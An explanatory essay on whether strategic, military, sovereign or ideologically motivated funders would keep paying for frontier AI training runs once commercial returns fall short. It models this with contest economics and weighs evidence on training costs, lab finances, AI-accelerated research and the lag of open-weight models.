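# Strategic, national-security and ideological funding of AI scaling beyond commercial returns

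## The economic limit on AI scaling and who pays for it now

AI scaling means making AI models more capable by using more computation to train them. The largest models cost more with each generation, and up to late 2026 private companies have paid nearly all of that cost from profits, loans and share sales, expecting to earn it back. Many people therefore expect scaling to stop once a larger model no longer repays its cost. Whether it does depends on who else is willing to pay. Governments, militaries and state-owned investment funds might be willing, as might founders who consider artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) worth almost any loss.

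### Training runs, and why larger ones have worked

A language model begins as a huge set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, across trillions of words, and the training software adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. In later stages, the model attempts problems and the software reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Engineers count all this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP) and call it compute, a word that also covers the chips that perform it.

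A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable models of its time. The largest run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

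With more compute, developers can train a larger model, use more text or give the model more practice on problems, and results have tended to improve as they do. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that compute is the main driver of progress, and that performance on a task tends to keep improving predictably once it starts to respond to scale. In response to the objection that clever algorithms and good data also matter, the report argues that the most valuable algorithms have been those that let developers use more compute, and that data will not run short for some years.

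A larger model is not necessarily a better one, though. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 trained on more data than any model before it but was not markedly better than smaller rivals. One suspected reason is that xAI lacked the training methods other labs had worked out in smaller experiments. Researchers therefore use the term effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for how well the hardware is used and how efficient the training methods are.

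AI scaling reaches an economic limit when a larger training run is technically possible but nobody will pay for it. A technical limit would apply regardless of spending, for example if useful data ran out or extra compute stopped improving models. The two overlap, since a shortage of chips or electricity often means only that getting more of them soon is very expensive. Epoch AI found no compelling technical reason for growth to stop before 2030, and listed a change in investor sentiment among the most credible causes of a slowdown.

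### The economic-wall argument

The claim that money will stop scaling before physics does, the economic-wall argument for short, rests on three premises:

1. Larger runs need ever more money.
2. Only profit-seeking investors supply that money.
3. At some size, the returns will fall short of the cost.

If all three hold, scaling ends while the next run is still technically possible.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) compares the growth of leading labs' compute with that of the world's supply. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute each year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled each year. A lab can outgrow the total supply like this only while its share is small. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the AI compute in operation, and the five labs with the most compute together probably used less than half. If the top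 two labs started with a fifth of the total and kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's supply tripled, they would have about 80 percent of it in five years.

From then on, the labs can grow only as fast as the whole industry builds. To sustain fourfold growth, the world would have to more than double its capital expenditure on AI (spending on long-lived assets, mainly data centers, chips and power supply) every year, even with better chips. If spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of the present US economy. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI begins to speed up the economy dramatically. Otherwise, AI scaling would more likely slow. Epoch AI does not predict a sudden halt, since even flat spending would add chips for years.

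The premise about rising costs is well supported as long as developers try to maintain the old pace. The premise about returns is a forecast, and the labs' revenues in 2026 give it little support so far. The subject here is the remaining premise, usually unstated, that only profit-seeking investors will pay. This is close to true in 2026, but that doesn't settle whether it would stay true if those investors pulled back.

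### One run against the whole build-out

People who discuss the cost of AI often confuse the cost of the largest single training run with the world's annual spending on AI data centers, which is at least several hundred times as large.

*The price of the frontier* (Poleg) has the newest public series of cost estimates for single training runs, based on Epoch AI's model database up to July 2026. The most expensive known run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates cover energy and the share of the hardware's working life that the run used, but not staff pay, which made up 29 to 49 percent of development cost in an earlier Epoch AI study of frontier models. That study also projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

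A rough version of the calculation is easy to do. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars this way:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilization × 3,600) × price of one chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. For the Nvidia chips in their study, the peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 35 percent utilization and a rental price of $2 an hour, a run using Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 400 million chip-hours and cost about $800 million. At 15 percent and $3, the unfavorable ends of the ranges Denain and Wu use for ordinary pretraining, it would cost $2.8 billion. The labs have published little about their runs since early 2025, and some have probably trained larger models than Grok 4 by now, so a true cost above $1 billion would not be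 surprising.

Developers also spend compute before the final run, on small-scale experiments, synthetic training data, and models they never release. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which Denain and Wu attribute only about $500 million to the final runs of released models. The share for final runs was 23 percent at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. Three companies are a small sample, but if OpenAI's ratio still holds, an $800 million final run is part of a research program costing around $8 billion. A follower that already knows which ideas work could in principle skip much of that research.

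Epoch AI estimated in May that capital expenditure on AI chips and data centers was heading for a rate of nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026. That is almost 1 percent of world output and 3 percent of US output. Most of this hardware is never used for frontier training runs. It is used to answer users' questions, rank posts and ads on social media, and serve the cloud companies' other customers. When Epoch AI wrote *AI in 2030*, a frontier run used about 2.5 percent of installed capacity while it lasted.

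Owning a computing cluster costs far more than the share attributable to any one model. A one-gigawatt data center requires about $38 billion in upfront capital expenditure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and its owner will use it for years of experiments, training runs and customer traffic. The gap widens as clusters grow. If the trends in *AI in 2030* continue, the cluster behind a leading model in 2030 would cost about $200 billion, while the model's share of that cost would be in the billions.

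How much a funder has to spend depends on its goal. One more frontier model would cost billions of dollars if the funder can rent the chips, while keeping the entire build-out growing after private investors have left would cost roughly a trillion dollars a year.

### Who pays in late 2026

Four American technology companies are the largest funders of AI scaling. The October column below uses figures from the Fortune article *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The January column uses figures from *Follow the CAPEX*, by the industry analyst Charles Fitzgerald (2026).

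| Company | 2026 capital expenditure, as planned in January | As planned in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | up to $145 billion |

The total is up to $740 billion. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion more. Not all of this spending is on AI, but AI explains the growth. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

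For most of the past decade these companies could pay for such things out of their own earnings. In the third quarter of 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all had negative free cash flow, meaning that they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Microsoft was the exception. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes companies that increasingly borrow to cover the shortfall. Borrowing gives lenders a say in what gets built, because a company that relies on bonds has to persuade them repeatedly, as well as its own managers and shareholders.

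OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rent most of their compute from the big cloud companies. Their rent helps to repay data centers that already appear in the table, so adding it to the total would count the same money twice. According to Epoch AI's tracker, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in July to September 2026. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for the year.

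Customers pay a growing share of this, and investors pay the rest. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public in October, and still had $131 billion of it, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The listing on November 19 raised another $81.3 billion, which Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) reports as the largest initial public offering ever, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June. It valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Combs (2026) in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*. But Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and the cash on hand and the listing proceeds together would cover about a quarter of that. The rest would have to come from future revenue or further investment.

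Lenders have shown that they will take the risk of lending against forecast revenue. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualized revenue in November 2025, when it announced a $50 billion plan for American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing the build-out, and lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue grew sharply.

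Some of the money is already not purely commercial. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Kyle Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi, already held a stake in Anthropic and did very well from the listing. Investors also do not necessarily control how their money is spent. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote, so outside investors can sell their shares or refuse to buy more, but they cannot outvote the founders on a decision to keep spending.

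### Losses, revenues and the fall in AI shares

Most of the $104 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion, is an accounting effect. Anthropic had issued notes convertible into shares, and as the shares rose in value, it had to book the higher value of the notes as a loss. Mowshowitz attributes the first-half loss of about $80 billion to this effect and reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the same months. The operating figures for the third quarter are a better guide to the company's finances. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in that quarter.

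OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, does lose money on this scale. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent a little over two dollars for every dollar of revenue. The two companies' revenues are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. A company with losses this large needs investors to keep funding it, which is why people consider proposals for state rescues of AI companies at all.

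Investors became less willing to fund AI scaling in the autumn of 2026. On October 30 the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.9 percent and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the fall to the scale of AI spending, vanishing free cash flow and a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Technology shares were still in a slump when Anthropic listed three weeks later. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by issuing shares and give lenders and boards a reason to examine spending more closely, although they do not in themselves cancel data centers. Kelvin Wong, an analyst at the trading firm OANDA, told Xinhua that a sustained fall in Anthropic's share price could lead investors to reassess the value of AI companies more widely.

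Still, the fall is evidence that private money can tighten, but only weak evidence that it had tightened by November. The four big companies' combined plans for the year barely changed between July and October. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes the cut to suppliers delivering capacity late. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its advertised range of $70 to $78, and they traded at around $100 soon after the opening.

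The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third. If that rate lasted, its revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, while its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50 percent between the second quarter and the third, while the costs implied by its adjusted figures rose by about 25 percent. Its loss still grew because those costs started at two and a half times revenue.

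## How a non-commercial motive changes the decision to fund a larger training run

A company that trains a model to make money compares the cost of the run (C) with the revenue it expects the model to bring in (R), discounted for delay and risk. It pays if

R ≥ C

A government that fears a rival, or a founder who wants to reach AGI first, also cares about winning. Let W be what winning is worth to that funder, and p the amount by which this particular run raises its chance of winning. Such a funder pays if

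R + p × W ≥ C

The strategic premium, p × W, is the most the funder would pay for the run above its expected commercial return. The economic-wall argument leaves out this premium.

Suppose a training run costs $50 billion and would bring in $20 billion. A commercial funder would decline because it would lose $30 billion. A strategic funder that values winning at $2 trillion should fund the run if it raises the chance of winning by at least 1.5 percentage points, for example from 40 to 41.5 percent. That increase is worth 1.5 percent of $2 trillion, or $30 billion, which offsets the loss.

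No training run costs close to $50 billion yet, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives projections of at most $3 billion per model for late 2027. But a funder that can't rent the chips has to build the cluster first, which costs roughly ten times as much as the run, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A newcomer could therefore need a $30 billion cluster for a $3 billion run.

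The answer moves a great deal with W. With the same cost and revenue, these are the smallest improvements in the chance of winning that would justify the run:

| Value of winning (W) | Smallest p that justifies the run |
|---|---|
| $200 billion | 15 points |
| $500 billion | 6 points |
| $2 trillion | 1.5 points |
| $10 trillion | 0.3 points |
| $100 trillion | 0.03 points |

If the run cost $100 billion and still brought in $20 billion, a funder with a W of $2 trillion would need 4 percentage points instead of 1.5.

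p is the amount by which the run raises a country's chance of winning, which is easy to confuse with the chance itself. If a country has a 60 percent chance of winning with the run and would have a 59.9 percent chance without it, p is a tenth of a percentage point, and the run is worth at most $2 billion to the country beyond the revenue.

### Why a tiny chance of a huge prize is a weak guide

At the bottom of the table, a funder that values winning at a little less than a year of world output should pay $30 billion to improve its chance of winning by 0.03 percentage points. Nobody can estimate p that precisely. There are no past AGI races to learn from, and p could even be negative, for example if the rival steals the model or if the run ties up chips and engineers that a better project needed. With W at $100 trillion, raising the estimate of p from 0.01 to 0.05 points raises the premium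 from $10 billion to $50 billion, so the decision depends on a guess about hundredths of a point.

If 0.03 points are worth $30 billion, the same arithmetic justifies spending that much on any chip factory, espionage program or recruitment drive that might produce 0.03 points, and the funder can't pay for all of them. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so large that it outweighs any doubt about whether the stranger will pay. I doubt a finance ministry would accept that argument. The calculation is more useful when p is at least a few points, because then people who disagree about AGI can argue over evidence.

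W is mostly a matter of belief, and it affects what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of exercises about AGI at RAND, an American research organization that does much of its work for the US government. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual processes. This is evidence of what people recommend in an exercise, when they don't have to fund the response.

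Other RAND research gives reasons to use a smaller W. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that countries face a long contest over how widely they put AI to use, rather than a sprint to a clear finish line. If so, no country can win very much with a single training run. RAND has also argued that countries or firms that lose the first sprint could later overtake the winner if they handle the disruption from AI better. Both arguments are consistent with a premium, but a W of $100 trillion would be hard to defend.

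### The rival's spending

So far p has been a fixed number. In a race it depends on what the other side spends, and economists have a standard model for this, which Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Two rivals spend money they can't get back, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. If one side spends x and the other spends y, the first side can expect to gain

x ÷ (x + y) × W − x

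When a funder spends x dollars and its rival spends y, one more dollar raises the funder's chance of winning by y ÷ (x + y)². The funder keeps spending until that increase, multiplied by the value of the prize, W, equals one dollar. Equal rivals spend the same amount, so x = y and the condition becomes W ÷ 4x = 1. Each side therefore spends W ÷ 4, a quarter of the prize's value.

With W at $2 trillion, each side spends $500 billion and has a 50 percent chance of winning. It would have had the same chance if neither had spent anything. Yet neither side can improve its position by cutting back alone:

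- If it stops entirely, it saves $500 billion and gives up a half chance of $2 trillion, which is worth $1 trillion.
- If it cuts $30 billion, its chance falls by about 1.55 points, which costs it $31 billion.
- If it adds $30 billion, its chance rises by about 1.46 points, which is worth only $29 billion.

Spending can persist even when neither side gains on the other, because each run keeps the funder from falling behind. The relevant p is therefore the chance the funder would lose by skipping the run. A lack of progress against a rival after years of spending doesn't show that the money was wasted.

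Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, derives a more general formula that allows for different costs and for more or less effective spending. If sales return 40 cents of every dollar spent, as in the example of the $50 billion run, each side's net contribution is still $500 billion, but it now supports $833 billion of spending. In this model, commercial revenue adds to strategic money, so a collapse in revenue would reduce spending even if W stayed the same.

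People tend to spend more than the formula predicts. *Behavior in Contests* (Sheremeta, 2014) describes a 1989 experiment in which pairs of participants competed for $8. The formula predicts that each would spend $2, but they spent $2.24 on average. Across 30 contest experiments, the median overspend was 72 percent. Some of this is error, but in another experiment more than 40 percent of participants paid to compete for a prize of zero. Sheremeta accounts for this by adding a non-monetary value of winning to the prize, which is a small-scale version of the strategic premium. However, these were students playing for small sums, so the results may not apply to a treasury, which spends far more and is audited.

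In such a race, a state may be competing largely to avoid defeat. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If the multiple is one, equal progress leaves both states as secure as before, but a state that stops while its rival continues becomes less secure. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the loser gets almost nothing and a failed AGI would ruin everyone. Rational players then deploy AGI even when the expected value, after accounting for the risk of catastrophe, is negative, because waiting would not protect them from a rival's failure. This result depends heavily on the assumption that second place is nearly worthless, and Tan's players are deciding when to deploy AGI, not whether to pay for a training run. Still, the model shows how a government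 could have a large W while expecting little good from AGI.

Whether rivals keep spending also depends on whether a lead lasts. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, model long contests made up of many battles. When early wins accumulate, as in a tug-of-war, the trailing side eventually gives up and the leader can relax, so total spending stays well below the value of the prize. When the trailing side can always come back, total spending approaches the prize's full value. *Search Contests* (2026), which uses AI labs as a motivating example, also finds that rivals' total spending equals the full value of the prize if they can keep trying for a better result without limit, compared with half in Tullock's version.

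If a lead in AI compounds until it is decisive, winning is worth more, but a country that has clearly fallen behind has little reason to keep spending. The longest spending races are therefore likely to be between close rivals who keep overtaking each other.

Secrecy can also prolong a race. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose research carries a growing risk of disaster, until each would rather stop if the other did. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, racing forever becomes a possible outcome, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival to follow in time. Fudenberg and Koh note that the model may also apply to states. However, the firms in the model never run out of money, so it can't show how long rivals could afford to continue.

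### Three ways private returns can fail

Private investors might withdraw from a larger run because capability has stopped improving, capability is improving but competition removes the profit, or financing is no longer available. These reasons have very different effects on the strategic premium, though people who predict an economic wall often treat them as one. The figures below are invented, with C at $50 billion and W at $2 trillion throughout.

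| What goes wrong | R | p | R + p × W | Worth funding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financing dries up | $60 billion | 2.5 points | $110 billion | Yes |
| Competition removes the profit | $20 billion | 2.5 points | $70 billion | Yes |
| Capability stops improving | $20 billion | 0.25 points | $25 billion | No |

A shortage of financing is the easiest problem for strategic money to solve, because the model would still earn more than it cost. A state might only have to lend the money or guarantee a loan, and chips would probably be cheaper with fewer private buyers. A state could save one run this way, but it couldn't come close to replacing the market. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model in which annual AI capital expenditure reaches about $1.6 trillion in 2031. The state would also have to be sure that the problem was a shortage of financing. Lenders usually leave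 because they have lowered their estimate of R, and the two situations can look the same from outside.

Competition makes individual models lose their value quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked models sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models by changing one line of code. The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and about 96 percent within a year. Rivals' newer models took four fifths of the lost share. The market was growing so fast that the typical model still on sale after a year earned nearly as much as before, but if the market stopped growing, a company would have only months to recover the cost of a training run. OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch, so models probably lose share more slowly among large corporate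 customers with long contracts.

A state can often ignore this problem. If users get a better model at a lower price, the developer's lost profit is a gain for the economy, and the armed forces get the better model too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers in the race invest too little, because in their model the benefit that buyers get from a new version without paying for it is larger than the revenue the version takes from rivals. But the state's decision also depends on who the competitors are. If they are companies in the same country, the state may get its frontier model without paying anyone. If they are foreign and can match each new model in weeks, the run gives only a brief lead. With p at 1 point instead of 2.5, the run in the table would be worth $40 billion and the state should not fund it.

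Strategic money is much less likely to sustain scaling if capability plateaus. A larger run that produces hardly any improvement gives customers no reason to pay more and gives a government hardly any advantage over its rival, so R and p fall together. In Corchón's formula, spending is proportional to a term for how strongly it affects the chance of winning. If that term halves, equal rivals each spend an eighth of the prize instead of a quarter, and if it falls to zero, they spend nothing, however much they want to win.

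Strategic funders would be least likely to help if scaling had stopped working, which is one of the main reasons investors might leave. I think this is the best argument against expecting strategic funders to take over from them.

One reply is that military value can differ from market value. A model that is only slightly better at finding software flaws might attract few new customers but still get an intelligence agency into a network it couldn't enter before. For that agency, p may not have fallen much. This is plausible for particular abilities, but it supports specialized training more than ever-larger general models. During a plateau, a military might also do better to spend the money on running the models it already has.

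The other reply is that p is a belief, and believers may read a plateau as temporary. One disappointing run can have many causes, such as poor data or a mistake in the training method. To see how long a believer might keep paying, suppose the next run would add 2.5 points if scaling still works and nothing if it has ended. Suppose the chance of a disappointing result is 30 percent if scaling still works and 90 percent if it has ended. A funder who starts out 90 percent sure that scaling works should be 75 percent sure after one disappointment, 50 percent after two, 25 percent after three and 10 percent after four.

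If the prize W is worth $2 trillion and the gap is $30 billion, the funder needs to be at least 60 percent sure, so it stops after two disappointing runs. A funder who began at 50 percent would not pay for the first. If W were $10 trillion, 12 percent would be enough, and the funder would stop after four disappointing runs instead of two. A funder with a strong belief can keep scaling through a false plateau, which might matter a lot, but any funder who updates on evidence will eventually stop at a real one.

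### Who pays, and what makes them stop

The RAND paper *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025) sets out a framework of plausible futures for training foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks), organized by who pays. It starts from a debate in which some people think governments should coordinate national and even global resources, because the productivity gains and first-mover advantages could be enormous, while others think the private sector may well raise enough by itself. The framework is meant to help governments and companies decide when each way of funding makes sense.

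The two camps disagree about whether R alone will reach C. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares private and national projects with a partnership in which the United States and its allies would pool money for shared infrastructure. Pooling lowers each member's cost, but it also gives each member a reason to let the others pay, since all of them would share in the result.

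Funders respond differently to bad news, so it matters who pays. A funder seeking returns decides on commercial grounds, even if a state owns it. A sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) that buys AI shares for profit makes more money available, but it will sell for much the same reasons as a pension fund.

A loss-tolerant funder accepts losses up to some amount or for some period. A founder with $100 billion to spend could cover the $30 billion gap three times, and would then have to stop no matter how large W was. A price-insensitive funder keeps buying roughly the same amount when costs rise or expected returns fall, as a military may do with a weapon it considers essential. A funder can have one of these qualities without the other. The founder tolerates losses but is very sensitive to price, because if the run cost $100 billion, the gap would be $80 billion and the money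 would cover only one run. A defense ministry may care little about price and still have to stop as soon as its legislature cuts the budget. Loss-tolerant funders can push the economic wall back by a few runs, but removing it would take a price-insensitive funder with a very large budget.

State money can also sustain scaling without any official deciding that a run is worth the cost. The Hungarian economist János Kornai, who studied the planned economies of Eastern Europe, used the term "soft budget constraint" for the situation of an organization that expects the state to cover its losses. Its managers take less care over costs and ask for more investment, because failure won't close the organization.

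If the $50 billion run has a 20 percent chance of earning $100 billion and otherwise earns nothing, its expected revenue is $20 billion, and the company's owners should refuse to fund it. But if they think the state is at least 75 percent likely to cover the loss, they can expect at least to break even, and that belief can change their decision even if the rescue never comes. If the probability really is 75 percent, the state pays $30 billion on average. A strategic funder would have had to cover the same gap, but here nobody in government has asked whether p × W is worth that much.

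### Additionality

A government may also spend a great deal and add very little to AI scaling. Additionality is the part of a subsidy or investment that pays for something that would not have happened without it. A $30 billion grant for a training run is fully additional if the company would otherwise have canceled the run. If the company would have gone ahead anyway, the grant has no additionality and only makes the company's owners richer.

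Companies that receive a subsidy, or do business with its recipients, can also capture part of it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a subsidy for businesses that build products on someone else's AI model. The model's developer can offset some of the benefit by raising its license fee or making the model harder to adapt. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) examines compute subsidies such as those of Beijing, which offers companies 100 million yuan a year and covers up to 30 percent of their computing costs, and Shenzhen, which offers 500 million yuan and covers up to half. In its model, consumers can gain less than the subsidy costs, and the policy is worth its cost only if the companies' costs are low enough and the government picks a suitable rate. Both papers are theoretical and concern businesses that adapt or use models, so we can't use them to estimate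 how much frontier training a subsidy would produce.

Timing probably matters more for frontier training. In late 2026, the large technology companies are still buying about as many chips as they can get. A government that enters the market now will partly bid up prices and take chips that private buyers would have used. The same money would add much more compute after private companies had cut back, leaving chips unsold and data centers half empty.

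## Belief in AGI as a decisive prize among founders and investors

The decisive prize is the belief that whoever first builds AGI gains a lasting and overwhelming economic or military advantage. It is the most common reason for putting a huge value on winning, and some of the people who hold it control very large companies. The argument for it has four links:

1. AI takes over much of the work of AI research.
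2. AI therefore improves faster.
3. A small lead widens.
4. The leader gains an advantage that nobody can reverse.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would let one project dominate the world. He argued that whether any project gains this advantage depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and on how far the leading project is ahead of the next. If the transition takes a week and the lead is three months, the leader finishes before any other project starts. If the transition takes ten years, several projects finish at about the same time.

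Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument to investors and officials in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he calls a lead of months "potentially decisive in military conflict" and therefore expects the US government to take charge of AGI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a January 2025 essay on export controls that because AI can help build smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

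All four links have to hold, so someone who gives each a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain only 24 percent. At that probability, a $2 trillion prize has an expected value of $480 billion, and the $50 billion training run from the previous section would have to raise the chance of winning by 6.25 percentage points, instead of 1.5, to break even.

### AI that speeds up AI research

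The best evidence for the first two links comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's data on its models, training compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

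The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that outsiders can't check most of the evidence the team found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, so the company and its evaluator roughly agree.

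A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster methods would have to improve to produce that doubling. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and the methods' efficiency. If the two used to contribute equally and only the methods speed up, the methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If the methods used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

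Better methods in turn come from researchers' labor and from compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

rate of new methods = √(labor × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments stays the same, researchers need four to nine times as much labor to find new methods two to three times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra's rough guess for the present is ten times as much labor. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times. The formula is a simplification, and the self-reports are weak evidence because people are bad at judging how much a tool speeds them up.

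The same formula explains why someone who believes in automated research would want more chips. Increasing labor tenfold speeds up the discovery of methods only 3.2 times, because experiments become the bottleneck, but increasing experiment compute tenfold as well speeds it up ten times.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the prospect of AI automating AI research seriously, but see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended work. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. This doesn't contradict METR, whose evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. AI can make human researchers much faster while still being unable to replace them. The first link in the chain is therefore well supported in its weak form, in which AI speeds up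 researchers. But the chain probably requires the strong form, in which AI replaces them, since a lab that still depends on people can speed up only so much.

### Does a small lead widen?

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to measure because their developers publish the trained weights for anyone to download, so outsiders know exactly when a given level of ability became widely available. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days between each open-weight model's release and the first time a publicly available closed model reached the same score.

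| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 days |

By December 3 Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the best Chinese model, was 93 days behind. These lags go up and down, but they show no sign of the steady widening that the third link predicts. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on how long a task models can complete to find that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months on average. It also finds that open models are gaining. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but Epoch AI's average is similar, at four months.

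If Anthropic had moved at twice the old speed for a year while its followers kept the old speed, its lead would have grown from three months to seven and a half. The followers would have made twelve months of progress at the old speed, and Anthropic, starting three months ahead, would have reached that level after four and a half months. The lead did not grow like that, so either the followers sped up too or the public scores don't show all of it.

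Both are probably true. Raschka warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when one counts models it had not released. A constant lag in days can also hide a growing gap in ability, because three months at double speed bring as much progress as six months did before.

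The lag is longer in cybersecurity, a field that matters to armies and intelligence agencies. The best open-weight model there trails closed ones by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI. A spy agency with a better tool for breaking into networks could do a lot in six months, even if it then lost the advantage.

Followers keep up partly because leaders sell access to their models, which lets followers train weaker models on the outputs of stronger ones. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of using this method, called distillation. A lab that wanted its lead to last could stop selling its best models, but it would lose the revenue from them. A serious attempt to win the decisive prize could therefore need much more non-commercial money than ordinary competition does.

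In Bostrom's terms, the lead in late 2026 is roughly two to seven months, plus whatever the labs keep private. Cotra calculates that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. On those figures, followers would reach superintelligence a few months after the leader. The third link could still hold if most of the progress came in the last few weeks, when even a short lead would exceed the time remaining, and a single year of data can't rule that out.

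### An advantage that nobody can reverse

No evidence from 2026 tests the fourth link directly. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, through new weapons, drone swarms and superhuman hacking. Kapoor and colleagues answer that people and organizations, more than models' abilities, will determine how fast AI changes society. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by two of them for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without giving control of it to whoever developed them first.

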